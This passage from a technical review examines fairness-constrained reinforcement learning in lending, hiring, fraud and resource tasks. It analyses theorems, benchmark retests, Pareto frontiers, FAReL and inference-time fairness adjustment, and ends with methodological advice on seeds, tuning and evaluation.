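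### Why investment can lower the price

Over many rounds, a lender can accept investment candidates at a loss until their scores rise and they become profitable. Suppose everyone the lender accepts has reached the top score after $T_0$ of $T$ rounds. Leaving aside the few who default along the way, the argument of Jabbari and Wang limits the lost share of profit to

$$\frac{T_0\,(U^*+U^+-U^-)}{T\,U^*}$$

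where $U^*$ is the profit per person and round at the top score, $U^+$ is the gain from repayment and $U^-$, a negative number, is the loss from default. With $T_0=20$, $U^*=U^+=1$ and $U^-=-4$, this is $120/T$. The loss is at most 12% over 1,000 rounds and 1.2% over 10,000. Over 100 rounds, the bound guarantees nothing.

This argument weights every round equally, whereas most of the training methods described earlier discount later rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 20 rounds carry 18% of the total weight even if the process never ends, and with a factor of 0.9 they carry 88%. Under discounting, early losses therefore remain important however long the lender operates.

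The main theorem concerns a lender that accepts profitable applicants and investment candidates but drops anyone who defaults. It makes these assumptions:

- The lender never makes loans that both lose money and lower scores on average.
- Group 1's advantage among the people worth accepting is more than $\beta$ points, averaged over the whole group.
- People worth accepting default with a probability of at most $\beta/(N x_{\max})$, where $x_{\max}$ is the top score and $N$ is a large constant.
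- Each rise in score cuts the probability of default by at least two-thirds, and people with the top score never default.

Jabbari and Wang conclude that, with at least 99% probability, the gap between the mean scores eventually shrinks by more than $\beta/2$. The price of fairness falls to about the initial default probability if $\alpha$ is large enough to allow for people who never receive loans.

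The assumption about defaults removes most of the difficulty. If $\beta$ is 10 points on a 100-point scale and $N$ is 10, everyone worth accepting must repay at least 99% of the time. An investment candidate must meet this standard and still lose the lender money, so a default must cost the lender more than 99 times what a repayment earns. A lender that breaks even at an 80% repayment rate therefore can't have any investment candidates.

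The theorem also holds only if the groups have similar shares of people worth accepting, but its assumptions don't include this condition. Suppose 90% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 have scores of 90, and everyone else has a score of 20 and never gets a loan. The groups' means are 83 and 69. Once every borrower reaches 100, the means are 92 and 76, so the gap grows from 14 points to 16. The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes that people who reach the top score contribute equally to both means.

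A second theorem relies on repeated loans instead of near-certain repayment. The lender makes at least $5(C^+-C^-)\log T$ loans to a person before updating the score, where $C^+$ and $C^-$ are the score changes after repayment and default, and $T$ is the number of rounds. If repayment adds 3 points, default subtracts 1, and there are 100 rounds, the minimum is about 92 loans per update. The theorem also assumes that the expected change is a positive whole number at every score, which rules out borrowers whose scores would fall on average. Its proof has the same problem with unequal shares.

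Jabbari and Wang's simulation is more encouraging, because repayment probability rises linearly with the score, which violates the assumption about rapidly falling defaults. They simulated a million people for 100 rounds and averaged five runs. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than a lender that maximised immediate profit and two lenders that limited the gap at every step. This shows the value of planning ahead, but it does not measure how much profit is lost by requiring fairness, because maximising immediate profit does not maximise profit over 100 rounds.

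Even in this favourable setting, whether lending pays off depends on the horizon. The published settings give the lender a loss of 2 on default and the borrower a loss of 14 points, which contradicts the paper's own assumption, so the two numbers were probably swapped. An average member of group 2 starts with a 70% chance of repaying. With the numbers swapped back, a loan to that member on average loses the lender 2.80 and raises the borrower's score by 0.80. If the lender keeps lending to the whole group, its average loan becomes profitable after about 16 rounds, but it takes about 34 rounds to recover its earlier losses, so stopping after 20 would leave it with a net loss.

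### The retest on harsher terms

Valdrighi and colleagues' retest did not reproduce the first reports' finding that fairness constraints reduce return only slightly. In lending, A-PPO, FOCOPS and ELBERT-PO maintained their return only because they did not enforce the constraint, as they lacked data on the outcomes of refused applicants.

A-PPO with true labels is therefore the fairest comparison with the first reports. The table compares it with plain PPO. Earnings again exclude the starting 1,000. The last three rows are from a version of the school task in which the policy also receives three exam scores.

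| Task and criterion | Gap: PPO → A-PPO | Earnings: PPO → A-PPO | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, equal opportunity | 0.38 → 0.05 | 625 → 157 | 75% |
| Lending, accuracy parity | 0.04 → 0.08 | 625 → 418 | 33% |
| Lending, qualification parity | 0.42 → 0.42 | 607 → 557 | 8% |
| School, equal opportunity | 0.27 → 0.05 | 211 → 139 | 34% |
| School, accuracy parity | 0.06 → 0.05 | 211 → 180 | 15% |
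| School, qualification parity | 0.15 → 0.12 | 220 → 69 | 69% |
| School with exam scores, equal opportunity | 0.15 → 0.06 | 339 → 259 | 23% |
| School with exam scores, accuracy parity | 0.03 → 0.02 | 339 → 339 | 0% |
| School with exam scores, qualification parity | 0.16 → 0.14 | 327 → 107 | 67% |

The fairness constraint does not account for all of these losses. Under accuracy parity in lending, plain PPO already met the budget of 0.05, so meeting it required no loss of return. A-PPO nevertheless earned a third less than PPO and ended with a larger gap. A poorly trained fair policy can exaggerate the return lost to fairness, just as a poorly trained baseline can make fairness appear to increase return. Because each method was trained only once, poor training runs are hard to detect.

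A-PPO's 75% loss under equal opportunity also overstates how much return must be lost to meet the constraint. The semi-stochastic version of SELLF reached the same gap with a 48% loss, so at least 27 percentage points of A-PPO's loss came from the method rather than the constraint.

The lending terms explain why the retest found a larger loss than the first reports. A loan with repayment probability $p$ earns $p-0.8$ on average, so one loan with a 60% chance of repayment cancels the profit from one that is certain to be repaid. Plain PPO also started with a larger gap, 38 points compared with about 16 in the test by Xu and colleagues.

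A badly measured constraint can reduce return even more and also make decisions much less fair. For accuracy parity in lending, ELBERT-PO compared the accuracy of its decisions among accepted applicants only. It earned 90, which is 86% less than the 625 earned by plain PPO, and its true accuracy gap was 0.53, compared with 0.04 for plain PPO.

### When the cost is small, large or apparently negative

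The experiments and the theory point to four conditions that affect the loss.

| | Small cost | Large cost | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Groups are similar, or qualified people are easy to identify | One group has few qualified people, who are hard to tell from the rest | The baseline refuses profitable people in the lower-scoring group |
| Budget | The unconstrained policy nearly meets it | It is far below the unconstrained gap | The evaluation score subtracts any excess over it |
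| Dynamics | Accepted people improve and become profitable | Extra acceptances make people worse off | The gap reveals delayed harm before the reward does |
| Horizon | Early losses have time to pay off | The process ends before they do | Training discounts later profit, but the final score does not |

Different base rates alone do not make equal opportunity reduce return, since a lender with perfect predictions satisfies it without losing any. The school results are consistent with this: the loss under equal opportunity was 23% with the exam scores and 34% without them. This is weak evidence, because plain PPO also had a smaller gap to close when it was given the exam scores.

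Return rarely changes in proportion to the budget. In the two-rate example, closing the last points of the gap reduces return the most. A lender that reports only the return lost at its final budget leaves out how much of the gap it could have closed with little loss. In the school task with qualification parity, by contrast, A-PPO lost more than two-thirds of its earnings while narrowing the gap by two or three points. Decisions had little influence on who was qualified, so the penalty changed admissions substantially but barely affected the qualification gap.

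The way scores change in the lending retest leaves little room for the investment strategy. Repayment raises a borrower's score by one level and default lowers it by one, so only people with a repayment probability between 50% and 80% are candidates for investment. Many of the Black borrowers start below that range, and lending to them is not an investment even over a longer horizon.

Percentages are also misleading when there is little profit to lose, as in the bail task, where no method earned more than it would have by releasing nobody. The price of fairness divides by the best possible profit, so it is undefined if that profit is zero. For such tasks, the change in reward and the number of people accepted are more informative than a percentage loss.

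## Comparing methods across the whole trade-off

Most of the studies described so far report one return and one disparity for each method. If one method does better on both, it is the better choice at that setting. More often, one method gets a higher return and the other is fairer, and these numbers do not show which would get the higher return if both had the same disparity limit.

Suppose we train two methods at several budgets. This table gives invented figures for the highest return each method reaches without exceeding a given gap in true positive rates.

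| Largest gap allowed | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 | 96 |
| 10 points | 92 | 90 |
| 5 points | 80 | 84 |
| 2 points | 60 | 76 |

Method A is better for a lender that can accept a gap of 10 points, and method B is better for one that must stay within 5. A study that tested only A at 10 points and B at 5 would report returns of 92 and 84, which would make B look worse. But at the 5-point limit, A's return would fall by 12 to 80, below B's 84.

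Comparing whole frontiers avoids this mistake:

1. Train each method at a range of budgets or penalty weights, with several random seeds at each setting.
2. Measure return and disparity on new episodes, and average them over the seeds.
3. Discard every setting that is dominated, meaning that another setting of the same method is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.
4. For each disparity of interest, compare the highest returns among the settings that remain.

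Penalty weights need a wider sweep than budgets because nobody knows in advance what gap a weight will produce. When results are noisy, the third step also tends to keep settings that had lucky test runs. Measuring all the settings it keeps again on further episodes corrects for this.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) made this kind of comparison for one-time predictions, using 11,000 models trained on American survey data and equalized odds as the fairness criterion. The simplest method, which took the most accurate model and set a separate acceptance threshold for each group, matched or beat all the other methods tested at every level of disparity.

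Cruz and Hardt attribute earlier claims of improvement to two errors. Researchers had compared methods that allowed different amounts of disparity, and methods built on base models of different quality. To correct the second error, Cruz and Hardt take a fair model and choose its thresholds again for accuracy alone, which shows how accurate the underlying model is without the constraint.

Both errors also affect the lending benchmarks, where methods ended at different fairness gaps and plain PPO sometimes missed the most profitable policy. The success of simple thresholds may not carry over to these benchmarks, because lending decisions change the later pool of applicants. But adding group thresholds to a policy trained for profit would be easy to implement and would give any new method a baseline to beat.

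### Frontier points that a weighted sum misses

An easy way to trace a frontier is to maximise return minus $w$ times the gap for many values of $w$. This method can miss policies that no other single policy dominates, such as Z in the earlier example. On a plot of return against gap, Z lies below the straight line from X to Y, so no value of $w$ makes it optimal.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the Pareto front, which contains every undominated policy, from the convex hull, which contains only the policies that are best for some weighting of the objectives. Weighted sums can therefore miss policies on the Pareto front. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which includes a multi-objective version of PPO, lists this as a limitation of its weighted sums.

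Randomly mixing policies fills the gaps in the trade-off front if return and disparity are both expected sums. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that mixtures of deterministic policies from the convex hull are enough to cover the whole front. For instance, an equal mixture of X and Y dominates Z.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy, including these mixtures, if policies may randomise. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) states that weighted sums recover only the corners of the front. The two statements are compatible. When two policies tie for the best weighted score, their mixtures achieve the same score, but nothing in training favours a mixture over either policy.

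*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which this prevents any fixed weighting from working. A robot must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites, and as much of the rest as possible at its base. From the base it must go to a site, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. The best solution is to choose at random at every step, which gives exactly a third of the time in each place.

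Suppose each step at the base earns 1 and each step at a site earns $w$. If $w$ is below 1, the robot earns the most by spending half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the sites. If $w$ is above 1, it earns the most by staying at one site forever. At $w=1$, every policy earns the same. Unequal weights for the two sites make the robot ignore one of them.

The paper's remedy gives the policy the current multipliers as an input and keeps updating them after deployment. The robot then switches between policies and meets the requirement over a long run. A lender could switch between rules in the same way, but might then favour group 1 in some periods and group 2 in others.

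Because true positive rates are ratios, a mixture of two policies can earn less than the straight line between them would give, as with policies P and Q earlier. Researchers should therefore measure the mixture itself.

### FAReL: many policies to choose from

In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) argue that people cannot say in advance how much performance they would give up for fairness. Their framework, which builds on a 2023 workshop paper by Cimpean, Jonker and colleagues, produces many policies for people to choose from afterwards.

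FAReL extends the MDP to an fMDP:

$$\langle \mathcal S,\ \mathcal A,\ p,\ \mathcal R,\ \gamma,\ \mathcal F\rangle$$

The first five parts are the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. $\mathcal F$ is a set of feedback signals, which can show whether a decision was correct. The program keeps a history of states, actions, rewards and feedback, along with the individuals and groups each decision affected. People can belong to several groups at once and change groups, for example by growing older before they apply again.

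Each fairness measure turns the recent history into a number between −1 and 0, with 0 meaning perfectly fair. These numbers become rewards alongside the ordinary one. The equal-opportunity measure is the negative of the absolute gap in true positive rates over a sliding window. Two other measures assess individual fairness. The consistency measure compares the decision about each person with the decisions about the five most similar people. The pairwise measure compares the policy's action probabilities for every pair of people.

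Cimpean and colleagues train with the method from *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), which needs no weights on reward and fairness. The network receives the current state, the number of steps left and the user's target totals for reward and fairness. It learns to reach such targets by imitating its own earlier episodes, so one network can hold many policies. Each experiment used ten seeds and 500,000 steps.

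#### Hiring

In the hiring task, the agent builds a team of 100 employees from up to 1,000 applicants simulated from Belgian population statistics. It earns a reward for hiring a suitable applicant or rejecting an unsuitable one. The groups are men and women. The simulator reveals whether rejected applicants were suitable, which a real employer would not know.

The table shows the policy with the highest reward from each of several sets listed in the paper's appendix. Unfairness scores are totals over an episode, and lower is better. A DQN trained on reward alone achieved a best reward of 46.5.

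| Training objectives | Reward below best | Equal-opportunity gap | Pairwise unfairness | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.0 | 2.2 | 135.2 | 92.2 |
| Equal opportunity | 32.4 | 0.5 | 53.6 | 89.6 |
| Pairwise fairness | 31.9 | 7.6 | 34.9 | 62.7 |
| Consistency | 30.5 | 0.6 | 110.7 | 1.1 |
| Reward, equal opportunity, pairwise fairness | 20.7 | 0.6 | 74.3 | 49.8 |
| Reward, equal opportunity, consistency | 17.1 | 0.8 | 82.7 | 42.9 |

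If all these rewards are measured from the same best value, the last two policies lost 45% and 37% of it, although Cimpean and colleagues describe the loss as minor. Equal opportunity is little reason to accept such a loss. The policy trained on reward alone had a total gap of 2.2 over 1,000 steps, an average of only 0.2 percentage points, so it would already meet any ordinary budget.

Much of the loss is probably due to incomplete learning. A full frontier for reward and fairness includes a policy with the highest possible reward, since no other policy can dominate it. The runs with several objectives found no policy with a reward close to the first policy's, so they missed that end of the frontier.

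#### Fraud detection

In the fraud task, the agent decides which of up to 1,000 card transactions need a second authentication. About 10% are fraudulent, and the groups are customers from two continents. The DQN trained on reward alone reached a reward of 906, while FAReL's own learner reached at most 824, even when it optimised only reward.

The appendix lists 40 results from runs with several objectives and a window of 1,000 transactions. Five of them are undominated when we compare only reward and equal opportunity. The average gaps are based on the assumption that each episode had all 1,000 transactions.

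| Total reward | Average equal-opportunity gap | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 824 | 4.2 points | 0% |
| 735 | 2.9 points | 10.8% |
| 721 | 2.5 points | 12.5% |
| 665 | 2.1 points | 19.3% |
| 653 | 1.4 points | 20.8% |

A weighted sum would select only the policies that earned 824, 721 and 653, not the one that earned 735. But using the 824 policy in 22% of runs and the 721 policy in the rest gives the same average gap as the 735 policy, 2.9 points, and a higher average reward, 744.

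These results may be less reliable than they appear. All the fraud rewards are whole numbers, so each may come from a single episode. The result with a reward of 824 also appears in all four sets of objectives, with seven fairness scores identical to five decimal places. Separately trained networks are very unlikely to match so closely. More likely, the runs shared an episode from early in training, and if so, the score does not come from a new evaluation of a finished policy.

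#### Group and individual fairness

Cimpean and colleagues conclude that group and individual fairness need not imply each other, and lending examples confirm this. If a lender decides every loan by coin toss, true positive rates are equal across groups, but two identical applicants can get different decisions. If the lender instead applies one credit threshold to everyone, identical applicants get the same decision, but true positive rates can differ between groups.

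The two individual measures also conflict in the experiments. In hiring, the policy trained for consistency had almost no inconsistency but twice the pairwise unfairness of the policy trained for equal opportunity. A flaw in the pairwise measure may contribute to this. As printed, it penalizes a difference in treatment equally whether or not the two people are similar, so a policy that treats all applicants alike, qualified or not, gets the best score.

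This kind of uniform treatment may also explain why individual fairness unexpectedly improved when Cimpean and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 to the reward for men. In a population with 70% men, five of the ten listed policies scored exactly zero for demographic parity, equal opportunity and inconsistency. A policy that hires everyone or no one would also have these scores, so they are not evidence that the agent learned to resist a biased reward.

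### New fairness preferences without retraining

FAReL users must choose their fairness measures before training. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a policy trained only for total reward and changes its action probabilities at inference time. The paper's fairness goal, unlike equal opportunity, is a balance between several kinds of reward, such as the populations of two species.

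The objective is a weighted sum of the reward totals, sorted from smallest to largest, with the largest weight on the smallest total. With weights of 1 and 0.5, totals of 2 and 10 score 2 + 5 = 7. Adding 1 to the smaller total raises the score to 8, while adding 1 to the larger raises it to 7.5. The best action therefore depends on the totals so far, $\mathbf u$, as well as on the state.

A critic called QFair learns how each action affects the final score. It trains on recorded episodes of the original policy, with 10% random actions. The original policy's weights stay fixed, and the adjusted policy is

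$$\pi'(a\mid s,\mathbf u)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\zeta\,Q(s,\mathbf u,a)\big)$$

where $\zeta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the original policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and QFair scores them −1 and +1. With $\zeta=0.5$, the first probability falls to about 60%, and with $\zeta=1$ it falls to 35%.

Users can change $\zeta$ at any time. New fairness weights require a new critic, but it can learn from the same recorded episodes. The policy does not need retraining.

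The method was tested with PPO, A2C (another policy-gradient method) and DQN in three tasks: managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting three resources in a maze of four rooms, and harvesting four crops. The table gives the PPO results for the two tasks with published numbers. Inequality is near 1 when one resource or crop supplies all the reward.

| Task and policy | Total reward | Inequality | Smallest total |
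|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, PPO | 290 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Four rooms, adjusted PPO | 296 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Four rooms, PPO trained for fairness | 280 | 0.29 | 57.05 |
| Harvest, PPO | 700 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Harvest, adjusted PPO | 804 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Harvest, PPO trained for fairness | 483 | 0.28 | 52.12 |

The adjustment raised total reward in five of the six comparisons in these tasks and lowered it by 4% in the sixth, A2C in the four-rooms task. In the species task, the adjusted policies had the lowest inequality and competitive total reward. As in the lending benchmarks, the gains in total reward suggest that the original policies were not the best available.

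The fairness gains were modest in the other two tasks, because the least collected resource or crop still supplied almost nothing. Training PPO for fairness reduced inequality much more, with a loss of 3% in the four rooms and 31% in the harvest. Neither approach dominates the other. The published tables report only one setting per method, so they do not show whether a larger $\zeta$ could match the trained policy's equality with a smaller loss.

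The method would need changes for lending. It scales QFair's scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one across the actions. With only two actions, the scaled scores are always −1 and +1, so a tiny difference in fairness changes the decision as much as a large one. The adjustment also cannot introduce an action that the original policy never takes, so if a lender always refuses people with low credit scores, no value of $\zeta$ will change that.

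### What a sound comparison needs

A fair comparison gives every method the same tuning effort. Cruz and Hardt tried 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of model and fairness method on each dataset. Siddique and colleagues tuned their ordinary agents with an automatic search, but took the settings for their fairness-trained agents from an earlier paper. In the harvest task, A2C trained for fairness had an inequality of 0.9996, no better than ordinary A2C, which suggests that those settings did not suit the task. Valdrighi and colleagues also tuned unevenly, trying more settings for A-PPO than for ELBERT-PO.

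The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the difference. If the return varies between training runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two methods at the usual 5% significance level takes about

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per method. When the standard deviation is 10% of the return, detecting a 10% difference takes about 16 runs, and detecting a 5% difference takes about 63. Siddique and colleagues used 20 seeds for the species task, 10 for the four rooms and 5 for the harvest. Cimpean and colleagues used ten, as did Satija and colleagues in their robot tests and Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each method only once. These numbers are enough to detect large effects, but not a loss of a few percent when results vary this much.

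Researchers should measure disparity on episodes they did not use for training or for choosing the settings. Deng, Valdrighi and their colleagues evaluated their policies on additional episodes. Siddique and colleagues computed their fairness scores from 100 test episodes per agent. FAReL's repeated fraud result suggests that at least some of its scores do not meet this requirement.

Researchers should also report violations during training, because a method that ends within its budget may have exceeded it for most of the run. Summing the excess over all training episodes would allow a direct comparison. Satija and colleagues tracked the gap throughout training, and Stooke and colleagues did the same for safety costs. FAReL sets no budget, so it has no violations, but the disparity of its policies during training would still matter to a company that trained on real applicants.

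Finally, return should exclude the fairness term, or a penalty for unfairness will look like poor performance. Valdrighi, Cimpean, Siddique and their colleagues all report return and fairness separately. Yu and colleagues reported the bank's cash separately in the lending task, but their score in the attention task included the fairness term. The hiring tests with a bonus for men have a similar problem, because the reported reward includes the bonus. Cimpean and colleagues would have to rescore those policies with the original reward to show how the bias affected the team's quality.
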